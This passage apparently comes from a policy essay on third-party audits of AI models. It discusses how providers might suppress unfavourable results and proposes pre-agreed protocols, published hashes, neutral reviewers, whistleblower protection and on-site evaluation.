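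Auditors worry that a provider could use the same control to suppress bad news. Beers and Toner report that in the 2024 GPT-2 trial, each party could approve or deny every necessary computation. That seems fair before a test runs, when nobody knows the result, but a veto after the test is much more dangerous. If an audit covers 20 properties and finds problems with three, a provider could block those three on security grounds and leave a public report with 17 good results. Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators without enough privacy may also find it hard to convince others that their work is independent.

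The auditors have the stronger case on scores and written conclusions. A few hundred rounded numbers reveal almost nothing about the weights, so the risk of theft can't justify letting a provider veto the release of these results. The providers have a much stronger case for restricting adapters, sparse autoencoders and activations, and an auditor can usually report its findings without taking these away.

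Agreeing on the rules beforehand would settle most disputes. In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the auditor and a regulator agree on the audit code and data before the signed result goes to the public log. A provider that has accepted the code and the output format can't later block the result. This works for a fixed set of tests, but an auditor exploring an SAE can't specify every result in advance.

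For exploratory work, the enclave could publish a hash of each result as soon as it exists. The provider could still delay a release, but everyone would know how many results were missing. As with secret settings, the program should add a long random number to each result before hashing it, so that nobody can find the score by hashing guesses.

A neutral reviewer could decide the remaining cases. Brundage and colleagues cite guidance on the "clean teams" that companies use in mergers, small groups that see both companies' confidential data before a deal closes and pass on only what the rules allow. In an audit, the reviewer would decide only whether a result discloses something on an agreed list of secrets, such as the model's width or number of layers, not whether the finding is fair or embarrassing. The reviewer should have a deadline, perhaps two working days, after which the result goes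 out automatically. Finding a suitable person may be difficult, because few people understand model internals well and have no ties to either side.

Tlaie and Farrell say that confidentiality agreements must not harm whistleblowers. Otherwise, an auditor who found a serious danger might have to choose between staying silent and breaking the contract.

Another option is to bring the auditor to the artifacts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and notes that on-site evaluations are common in fields such as nuclear power. An auditor in a secure room could examine an SAE on a screen and leave with only written conclusions. This would make exploratory work much easier. However, the provider could watch what the auditor looked at, so it suits audits whose methods don't need to stay secret.
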